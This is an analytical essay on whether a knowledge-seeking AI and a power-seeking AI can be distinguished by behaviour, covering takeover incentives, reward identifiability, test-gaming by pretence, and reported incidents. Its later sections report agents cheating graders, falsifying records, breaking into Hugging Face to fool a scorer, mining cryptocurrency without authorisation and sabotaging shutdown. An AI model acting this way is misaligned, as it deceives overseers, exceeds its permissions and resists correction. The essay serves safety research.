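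K has a version of each of these reasons except the moral one, since it cares only about galaxies. Its designers could try to add a moral reason. Suppose they gave K an aversion to deceiving and seizing that was worth two tenfold increases in resources. In the logarithmic case, a takeover would then be worth 6p − 2, which can never exceed the 4 that K gets lawfully, so K would have no reason to prefer a takeover even if it were certain to succeed. If value were proportional to resources, the aversion would have to be worth 990,000 units to have the same effect.

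Carlsmith calls this "motivation control". He uses "option control" for changing what the AI can do, for example by improving security so that a takeover is less likely to work. Most of human life relies on both, as when we make burglary difficult and also teach children that it is wrong.

Fear of failure and dislike of the methods required would do much less to deter an AI that could easily take over the world in many different ways. It would have little reason to expect failure, and it could probably find a method that avoids whatever it dislikes. An AI that refused to lie, for instance, might find a way to take over using only true statements. A slight preference for having the power would then be enough to motivate it. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in this position if AI improved very quickly, but he doesn't think it is obvious.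 Slightly weaker AIs would already be guarding computer systems and watching for trouble, though they might decide to help the superintelligence instead.

### Crawford's case that the danger is overstated

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, called power-seeking AI "no more than a thought experiment" and found the evidence for it weak. He thought Turner's theorem added little to the intuition that it is better to have options. Anthropic had found that language models expressed desires for things like wealth and survival, but those models had learned from human writing, which is full of such desires. In OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to lock ramps away, but only after the seekers had started using them to get over walls. Testers also found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources and copying themselves.

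Crawford was describing the systems of mid-2023, and he accepted that larger and more capable ones might behave differently. His argument about incentives depends less on which systems existed at the time. He thinks that an AI would take a harmless goal to dangerous lengths only under extreme pressure to optimise, and that nobody has a commercial reason to apply that pressure. He mentions Arbital's example of an AI that uses up another star to make it very slightly more likely that a button stays pressed. No customer would want to pay for that, and an AI that understood return on investment would not suggest it.

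K would measure its return on investment in knowledge about galaxies, so an election campaign that led to a new power line could be an excellent investment. An AI that avoids wasting resources may still seek far more of them than its owners would like.

The commercial argument also assumes that AIs will have the goals companies intend. Companies want AIs that can run a business or a research programme on their own, which requires caring about results and finding unexpected ways to get them. If training is imprecise, one of those AIs could end up with a goal its makers never intended and would find absurd, such as an obsession with a button.

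Arbital considers building an AI that does not try too hard, but warns that it might create another AI that does. Crawford calls this piling speculation on speculation, but the scenario is less far-fetched than it sounds. Suppose K's designers made it dislike effort through one small part of its program. K might need very little effort to rent a server and copy itself there without that part.

Crawford's practical advice is still good. He advises against giving an advanced AI an unbounded goal and recommends limiting the resources it can use for anything it does. If designers managed to follow this advice, premise 1 would be false.

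### Whether a curious AI would keep people around

Musk accepts part of the case for K's behaviour. He told Patel that an AI has to exist to understand the universe, and would therefore want intelligence to last longer and spread further. He doubts that people could stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, but he thinks a curious AI would preserve humanity anyway because people are interesting. When he presented xAI in 2023, he argued that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars" (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

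Musk's best argument that a curious AI would spare humanity is that eliminating us would gain it only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, much like the ones it already had, and it would never find out what would have become of us. The physical figures partly support him. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI that had spread around the Sun would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. Before then, though, the Earth would be nearly all it had. The argument also does not apply to K, which is curious only about galaxies and has nothing to learn from watching people.

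Even an AI that was curious about everything might not treat people well. Alexander points out that many scientists are interested in fruit flies, which has not benefited the flies. An AI could find people fascinating and keep them in tanks. It could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer, as a control group. It could also let people flourish, see what happened and move on to less pleasant experiments, as scientists did with colonies of contented rats. Or it could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and then study simulations, which would take fewer resources. Alexander predicts that it would eventually take the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

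Orseau's mathematics partly supports these objections. His information-seeking agent would value watching people only until it could predict them, and it would get no extra reward for learning about people who are free.

Patel similarly objected that humans want to understand the universe but have not tried to spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that we could have wiped chimpanzees out but have set up protected zones for them instead. A protected zone is better than extinction, but it is also a form of confinement. Patel then asked why an AI would not prefer something else it could make from the atoms in people. Musk compared people with identical robots, and Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy,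 healthy, free people are not a very efficient way to produce truths. They therefore expect an AI that valued truth above everything else to be lethal.

Alexander doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI. Training can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. One AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and realise that this would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Another might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex, much like Orseau's agent with its detuned television. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

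xAI has already had trouble getting the truth-seeking it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the company instructed its model, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This says little about what a superintelligence would find interesting, but it does show how far a system can stray from a short description of what its makers want.

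To address the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, xAI's current safety policy relies on oversight, training against deception and sycophancy, and tests of AI agents in controlled environments, rather than on curiosity. The policy, which took effect on 30 June, still describes the mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI" (xAI, 2026). It calls the exact scenarios for losing control speculative, and it allows the company to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk.

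Musk repeated the idea to Isaacson in October 2026, although he also thought a superintelligence would probably not care about us, and might leave us alone much as we leave chimpanzees in the jungle. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview released on 1 December, he suggests that AI should instead aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Putting people in tanks would conflict with that goal, even if the results were interesting. But an AI that pursued it would still need chips, electricity and permission to use them.

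## Why the same behaviour fits a wish for knowledge and a wish for power

Premise 5 is that P, which wants power itself, would behave as K does during the period when anyone observes them. If so, the two systems are observationally equivalent, meaning they behave alike in every situation an observer has seen.

Whether K and P are equivalent depends on what the observer can see. An electricity company that sees only their bills could watch them for years without finding a difference, but an engineer who can see what the chips are computing might find one quickly. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines two hypotheses about what a system is aiming for as equivalent under a test if they give the same probability to every set of results the test could produce, however much they differ outside it.

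High capability makes premise 5 more plausible. Arbital points out that two strong chess programs are more likely to solve a puzzle the same way than two weak ones, because weak programs have their own quirks. If there is one best way to get a grid connection, K and P will both find it.

### A race with three periods

A simple example shows how long a system that seeks knowledge (K) and one that seeks power (P) can behave alike. Each starts with one unit of resources and has T periods. In each period, it can either acquire more resources, which multiplies its total by g, or use what it has to simulate galaxies. K aims to do as much simulation as possible over the T periods, while P aims to hold as many resources as possible at the end.

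P should obviously acquire in every period. K should do all its acquiring before any simulating, because moving a period of simulation to just after a period of acquisition makes that simulation g times as large. K therefore only has to decide when to stop acquiring. With k periods left and R units of resources, simulating from now on gives a total of kR. Acquiring once more and then simulating gives (k − 1)gR. K does better to acquire once more when

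g > k/(k − 1).

Suppose g is 10 and T is 3. The right-hand side is 1.5 with three periods left and 2 with two left. Both are less than g, so K acquires in the first two periods. In the last period it simulates, because it would have no time to use anything more it acquired.

| Period | K | P | K's resources afterwards | P's resources afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acquires | Acquires | 10 | 10 |
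| 2 | Acquires | Acquires | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Simulates | Acquires | 100 | 1,000 |

K ends with 100 units of simulation, but would have had only 3 if it had simulated from the start. An observer cannot tell the two systems apart until the third period, and by then each has 100 times what it started with.

When growth is slower, K stops acquiring resources earlier. If g is 1.2, K starts simulating when about six periods remain (at exactly six, acquiring and simulating are equally good). With a hundred periods in total, K still acquires for the first 94 and multiplies its resources by about 28 million before it starts simulating. With only three periods, K simulates from the beginning while P acquires, so premise 5 is false from the start.

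The observer also needs to know the deadline. Suppose g is 1.2 and the system is K with a hundred periods, but she believes it has ten. She expects K to be simulating by the sixth period, so when she sees the system still acquiring, she wrongly concludes that it is P.

With no deadline, K may postpone its astronomy forever, because one more period of acquisition would always make all its later simulation g times as large. If it follows this reasoning every time, it never simulates anything, which is the worst possible result by its own standard, and no observer could ever tell it from P.

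K will stop putting off its simulations if it prefers strongly enough to learn sooner. Suppose each period of delay multiplies the value of a simulation by γ. Waiting is then worthwhile only while γg is greater than 1. At g = 1.2, a K that discounts by 20% per period starts immediately, because 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96, but one that discounts by 10% keeps waiting. K will also start once growth slows enough, as it must when there is no more sunlight to collect.

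K's behaviour also diverges from P's sooner if extra resources bring diminishing returns. Suppose K starts with 10 units, g is 10, T is 3, and a period of simulation is worth the logarithm (to base 10) of the resources K uses. Acquiring once and then simulating twice gives 2 + 2 = 4, while simulating throughout gives 3, as does acquiring twice and then simulating once. K therefore diverges from P in the second period, when it starts simulating. A K that wants ever finer detail would diverge sooner than one that wants to simulate as many galaxies as possible.

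The example leaves out the operators, who want to see results. In the galaxy case, both systems therefore simulate from the start, so an observer cannot tell that a system is K from the fact that it does astronomy. P will do as much astronomy as K as long as astronomy is the best way to get more machines.

### What an observer should believe

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of behaviour, b, on the odds that a system is K and not P:

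Pr(K | b) / Pr(P | b) = [Pr(K) / Pr(P)] × [Pr(b | K) / Pr(b | P)].

Both systems are certain to acquire in the first two periods of the race, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The odds need not be even to begin with. Someone who has read the design documents and starts at 9 to 1 in favour of K should still be at 9 to 1 after those two periods.

The same behaviour can still be alarming. The observer might also consider a third system, M, that wants only to finish a fixed catalogue of galaxies and has a 10% chance of bidding for most of the region's electricity. K and P are both certain to bid, and she starts by giving each of the three a probability of one third. After she sees a bid, K and P each have a probability of 48%, and M has 5%. The bid is strong evidence that the system wants a great deal of electricity, but it doesn't help her tell whether the system is K or P.

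To learn more, she has to find something that K and P would do with different probabilities. Suppose the operators offer a much better galaxy model in exchange for control of a power station. K accepts with probability 0.9 and P with probability 0.2. If the observer began at even odds and the system accepts, the probability that it is K rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82.

However, P may realise that the offer is a test. If it pretends to be K and accepts with probability 0.85, then seeing it accept raises the probability that the system is K only to 0.51. The observer probably doesn't know whether P would pretend, so the middle row of the table uses a 50% chance that it would.

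| How P responds | Probability of K if the system accepts | Probability of K if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly, accepting 20% of the time | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Even chance of honesty or pretence | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| With pretence, accepting 85% of the time | 0.51 | 0.40 |

If P pretended and each answer were independent of the last, the observer would need 27 acceptances in a row to be as confident as one acceptance would make them if P were honest. P would have given up 27 power stations by then, so it would probably have stopped pretending. An answer is better evidence the more P would have to give up to fake it.

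Training has the same limitation as the observer, because it selects for behaviour and not for the motive behind it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that rival predictions about what powerful AIs will want share the justification that each motive would produce behaviour that training rewards. The follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three possibilities. An AI might want influence after training, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake; it might want influence as a means to some long-term goal; or it might have a collection of habits that happened to score well. If one way of behaving scores best, all three produce it. Training could therefore favour P as much as K, even if the designers rewarded only good astronomy.

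### Inferring a goal from what a system does

Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. It means working backwards from a system's behaviour to its reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that would make an observed policy the best one. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let P_a be the same table for a system that always takes action a. The policy is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

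(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy would increase that expected reward. Many reward functions usually meet this condition, and a reward of zero everywhere always does. If the reward is always zero, the system has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another, so lobbying a council meets the condition as well as any other behaviour does.

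Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If a system acquires first in the three-period race, this rule slightly favours P, even if the system is K, because P would lose more by simulating early. P loses 90% of what it could have had if it simulates in either of the first two periods. K loses 89% if it simulates in the first period and 80% if it starts in the second.

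More data from the same situation won't show what an agent values, but data from a different situation might. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little, and pass through y when that doesn't make the journey longer. Both explanations fit every step it takes. When the experimenter moves the walls, she finds that the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

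A real system might have mixed motives like these. According to Arbital, people have a curiosity that doesn't depend on how they use the facts, because natural selection made them want something useful for its own sake. A similar process could give a mostly scientific K some liking for control. Suppose K values each unit of resources held at the end of the race at λ units of simulation. With g = 10 and T = 3, acquiring in the last period gives it 1,000λ and simulating gives 100 + 100λ, so it simulates whenever λ is less than 1/9.

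An observer who watched this system to the end would see it do exactly what K does. She would have to change the growth rate to detect its liking for control. In general, the system keeps acquiring in the last period if λ is greater than 1/(g − 1). If λ is 0.05, it acts like K when g is below 21 and like P when g is above 21. A system that seems to want only knowledge on a slow-growing site could turn out to want power when growth is fast.

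Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely set the rules of the environment needs few experiments. She finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. Then, for every other state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each round halves the uncertainty about all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision she wants. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, by contrast, the best method limited to one maze produced an estimate of some square's reward that was off by more than 5, on a scale where the largest reward was 10.

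Smaller changes can be enough. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if an agent acts with some randomness but favours better actions, observers can recover its reward function, up to an added constant, by watching it under two discount rates or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this to work, which an observer can easily check. In the race, changing the deadline can also distinguish K from P, because they act alike in the first period if there are three periods but differently if there is only one.

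### What no amount of data can separate

Some reward functions differ on paper and still lead to the same behaviour everywhere. The simplest cases are changes of units, as when someone adds 5 to every reward or doubles them all. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue more interesting ones. One is potential shaping, which gives each state a credit Φ and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

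γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and holding a power station carries a credit of 10. K gets 9 extra points in the period when it gains a station, loses 1 point in each later period that it keeps it, and loses 10 in the period when it gives it up. If K keeps the station forever, the later losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points after discounting, which cancels the gain. If K gives the station up after one period, the discounted loss is 10 × 0.9 = 9 points, which also cancels the gain. So this K gets a bonus for gaining power but behaves exactly like the original K in every environment, provided its patience doesn't change.

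The condition about patience connects this to the result of Cao and his co-authors. With the same bonuses but a discount rate of 0.5, the losses from keeping the station total only 1 point, leaving a net gain of 8. An impatient version of this K would want power stations even if they were useless for astronomy.

What an observer can learn also depends on which situations the system has been in. Skalse and colleagues prove that records of a perfect decision-maker's behaviour put almost no limits on what its rewards could be in situations it never entered, except that entering them must not have looked better to it than what it did. Nobody has seen K or P in full control of a region's electricity. If the system has had no way to take control so far, its record is almost no evidence of what it would do with that control.

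They also show that rewards learned in one environment may be compatible with almost any behaviour in another where the system's actions have different effects. This result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, as well as on the action and the state in which the system took it. The observer of K has the same problem, because she sees how it acts while the council can refuse an application and wants to know how it will act once the council can't.

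The ambiguity often doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues stress that an observer can ignore it if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to her question. For example, someone who wants to know whether the system will ask for more machines next month does not have to decide between K and P.

A wrong guess about why someone made a choice matters more when somebody acts on it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and care about her health. Her choice is the same either way, but a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The paper also proves that a standard way of learning rewards from people's comparisons can credit a state with the whole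 value of what it leads to.

Their toy example has a starting state, a stepping stone and a goal. Suppose the agent gets away from the start only once in a hundred tries, loses 1 point for each step it spends on the stepping stone, and gains 1,000 points at the goal, which sends it back to the start. Cycling through the three states earns almost 10 points per step on average. Now suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives the stepping stone 50 points. Staying there then appears to earn 50 points per step, compared with about 10 for cycling, so the agent stays for ever and its true average is −1 point per step, the worst possible.

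K collects power stations as a means to knowledge. If engineers watched it do this, mistakenly concluded that it wanted power stations for their own sake, and rewarded a successor for collecting them, the successor would be much closer to P. The engineers would have trained it to want power itself.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour will not recover their goals. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the method that turns the reward function into behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. A system that lobbies the council might want knowledge and plan well, or it might want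 ignorance and always choose the worst available plan.

The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, though it sounds perverse. If we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. Other odd explanations are about as short as any that fit. For example, the agent might have no desires and follow a script, or it might want only to perform the actions it performs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is longer than these, because it would have to include which mistakes they make and how often.

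Their argument applies only partly to K and P. The assumption that both systems plan superbly rules out the lover of knowledge's perverse twin. It doesn't rule out a system whose goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs, since a perfect planner with that goal would perform them too. The conjecture about length also has less force here, because designers could have written K's goal in a few lines.

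But an observer still can't rely on simplicity to distinguish P from K. "Hold as many resources as possible" may well be shorter to program than "learn how galaxies form", which needs a definition of a galaxy. A preference for short explanations could then favour P even if the designers had built K. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals and which kinds of error are likely, and that she cannot get these from behaviour alone. For an artificial system, she could base some of these assumptions on records of how people built and trained it.

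### Whether the two systems want different things

Some philosophers and economists would ask what it means to say that one system wants knowledge and another wants power if both act alike. In his theory of revealed preference, the economist Paul Samuelson inferred what people prefer from what they choose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a desire if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that desire. Donald Davidson, another philosopher, held that people's beliefs and desires are those an interpreter would attribute to them in making the best overall sense of what they say and do.

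These views are most persuasive about systems that would act alike in every possible situation. Amin and Singh likewise treat reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. The version of K that gets cancelling bonuses for power stations is a borderline case. Someone who thinks of desires as inner states might insist that it does want power, but that something else always offsets this desire. Dennett could reply that the bonus is only an odd way of tallying K's rewards.

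K and P are not a pair of this kind, because they act alike only in the situations somebody has observed. A wine glass that stays in its cupboard for fifty years is still fragile, since it would have broken if anyone had dropped it. Similarly, if the operators switch off both systems after the second period of the race, it is still true that K would have simulated in the third period and P would have acquired. Dennett's test is about prediction, and the predictions for K and P differ, so he can agree that they want different things.

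The conclusion that K and P wanted the same thing until the third period follows only if we count just the choices each system actually made. That version of revealed preference also has trouble with ordinary cases. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a person who fails to do something she could have done did not necessarily want to fail.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the more radical objection that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. They discuss a proposal to measure this by how well we can predict the system's behaviour if we assume it is pursuing the goal. Their main example is a mouse looking for cheese, which might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or only to have it. However carefully an observer describes the goal, a slightly more specific one always fits just as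 well. They conclude that such measurements show how well a model fits a system and do not reveal a goal inside it.

The same uncertainty applies to K. It might want to know how galaxies form, or only how nearby galaxies form, or to be the one who finds out. Its behaviour may never settle which, and there may be no exact answer. But the difference between K and P is still clear, just as it can be clear that a mouse does not want the cat even when it is unclear whether it wants cheddar or any cheese. K would permanently give up a power station in exchange for enough knowledge, and P would not.

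Their other examples show when behaviour is uninformative. If there is no cheese in the maze, no path is better than any other for getting cheese, so the mouse's path is no evidence about what it wants. Likewise, if the telescopes are broken and K already has all the machines it can use, nothing it does will affect what it learns, so an observer will learn little about what it wants by watching it.

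### Where K and P must part

A chess program defends its pawns because they help it win, though someone watching might conclude that it values pawns for their own sake. Arbital points out that a good program will give up a pawn as soon as that is the surest way to win, which shows that the pawns were only a means. For K, the equivalent is any situation where the best move for knowledge is a bad move for power.

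| Situation | K | P |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance to use its resources | Spends them on simulation | Keeps them |
| Final offer of a better galaxy model in exchange for control | Accepts if the model is worth more to it than what it could learn by keeping control | Refuses |
| Control that is useless for astronomy and can't be sold, at a small price | Declines | Pays |
| Decisive experiment that would destroy a power station | Runs it if it expects to learn enough | Declines |
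| Successor that would be better at astronomy | Hands over, if its goal is only that an accurate model should exist | Keeps the machines |
| Every question about galaxies answered | Stops acquiring | Goes on acquiring |
| Nobody left who can refuse it anything | Goes on studying galaxies | Abandons the galaxy models |

The table describes what each system would do if nothing else depended on its answer. While people are watching, P also has to consider what they will do next. Suppose that by accepting an offer, P would lose 100 units of control but have a 30% chance of winning enough trust to gain 1,000 units later. The expected gain is 300 units, so P accepts and looks like K. If P would lose 500 units by accepting, it refuses.

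K can look like P in the same way. Suppose K expects to gain knowledge worth 40 units from the control it would give up, and the operators promise it a model worth 60. K should accept only if it thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to keep their promise. It might also refuse in the hope of a better offer. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a version of this problem in which a mouse sees another mouse walk away from the cheese and can't tell whether the other mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

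A good test therefore has to offer K more knowledge than the control would bring it, and make P give up more power than it could hope to win back by pretending. It also has to look real. Santos-Grueiro proves that if a system can pick up any sign that it is being tested, and its behaviour can depend on that sign, then good behaviour in a limited set of tests shows only that it belongs to the group of systems that behave well in those tests, not what it is aiming for. Even an unreliable sign could be enough, such as a slight difference between how people write test questions and ordinary requests. Tests can still catch systems that behave badly during them, but P has a strong reason to look for signs of a test, and a superintelligence would be good at finding them.

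Unless the observer can also read the system's reasoning or its internal workings, she has to rely on situations where pretending would set back the system's real goal too much. Several of those in the table come too late to be much use as a warning. Once nobody can refuse the system anything, people can no longer respond to what its behaviour reveals. The last chance to use resources comes after the system has gathered them, and an open-ended K may never run out of questions.

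The operators could arrange the other situations earlier, but the three-period race shows that an early offer might have to be large. In the first period, the system holds 1 unit of resources and can run 1 unit of simulation. If K keeps control, it can expect to run a total of 100 units, so it would give up control for good only if the operators offered more than that. P would also turn down anything less.

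## What real AI systems show about reading motives from behaviour

Nobody has built K or P, but people have already had to work out why real AI systems broke rules or took resources. They have some advantages over the council in the galaxy case. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one sentence.

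METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

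METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked separately at means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

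"Motive" here covers more than a wish for power. An agent that would secretly rent extra machines to finish a spreadsheet has a motive, and so does one that wants machines for their own sake. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

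*Landmark new METR report* (2026), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using the older model GPT-3.5, but the account it had to use had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer would check only its output, searched the internet for somebody offering a free model, and used that instead. Anyone who saw only the network traffic would have seen an AI taking outside compute, but its reasoning suggested a much smaller aim. Opus had the same problem as K at the limit of the local grid.

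80,000 Hours traces this behaviour to training, which rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. Models usually have a limited compute budget, so extra compute makes approval more likely. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. A similar agent assigned to study galaxies might seek compute because it wants approval for its work, rather than because it wants knowledge or power.

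METR's statement about long-term power depends on the evidence it could see. It drew on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed privately, and cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Companies could remove private details from the report or withdraw without a public announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but a company could have had an incident that it never reported.

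### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing their hacking ability. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into a third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

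Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, at first believed the natural explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. She then spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

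METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different explanation, that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. By the time of the attack they could already produce the answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. They were trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

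The agents therefore attacked another company to learn about the scorer so that they could fool it, not out of curiosity. This is a real example of the pattern in Good's theorem, where an agent values information because it improves the agent's decisions. Someone who knew only that the agents were looking for information could have mistaken them for something like K.

Wanting to pass the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group, and others pressed them to do it. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

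Cotra considered the incident far more serious than any earlier public case. Six months before, a typical cheating agent worked alone and looked for a way to pass one test. She thought this incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, which would begin with the AI company itself. She expected that within another six months agents would be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside such a company. A reader of her essay suggested the simpler description that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer had become useful ways to do it.

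The two views mostly differ about what the behaviour will lead to. Cotra's halfway figure is a personal judgement with no scale to check it against, but she based it on how many agents there were and on their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. Agents pursuing a test score could show all of these. The task-completion view explains the agents' interest in the scorer well. It is weaker at explaining why an agent would sacrifice its own task, unless that agent had come to treat the group's task as its own.

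Despite their access, the investigators were limited in what they could say about motive. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents often made mistakes. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but larger ones would have been harder to notice. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't repeat the episode under different instructions to see whether it still attacked.

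METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

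Investigators know much less about why ROME, a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, reports that a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected faulty settings or an outside attacker, but the traffic kept coming back, and its timing matched episodes in the training logs when ROME was running code. The agent had been using the team's chips to mine, and in one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

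So the first explanation, an ordinary security problem, was wrong. News reports soon offered others. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), described an escape. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks, which would make ROME a small version of K.

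The paper's account doesn't support that. It quotes no reasoning in which ROME planned to spend the money, and it notes that the tasks neither asked for mining nor required it. Mining also took compute away from training, which would be a strange choice if ROME was trying to get more compute. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools by trial and error, but a side effect, unlike an instrumental action, need not serve a goal. ROME might have been seeking money, or it might have tried a series of commands that resembled something in its training text, with no further plan.

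Investigators could have tested these explanations by giving ROME free compute, or coins it could spend, and watching whether it kept mining. The team instead created tasks with hidden hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely, for use in later training. If that training works, the mining will stop and its purpose will remain unknown.

### Whether models resist being shut down

Researchers have run the kind of test that is missing for ROME on models facing shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of its first 100 runs. Many people took this as a sign that models wanted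 to survive.

For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test, varied the instructions, and ran each version 1,000 times on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so even looking around the file system counted as a failure.

| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied |
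|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning arrived | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown would come after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

A system that valued its own survival should resist shutdown most when it expects to be wiped, and should still resist after its work is done, when a system that only wanted to finish the work would have no reason to. Gemini behaved like a system that only wants to finish its work. In the runs where it disobeyed despite being told beforehand to allow a shutdown, its written reasoning was about finishing the problems or saving its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

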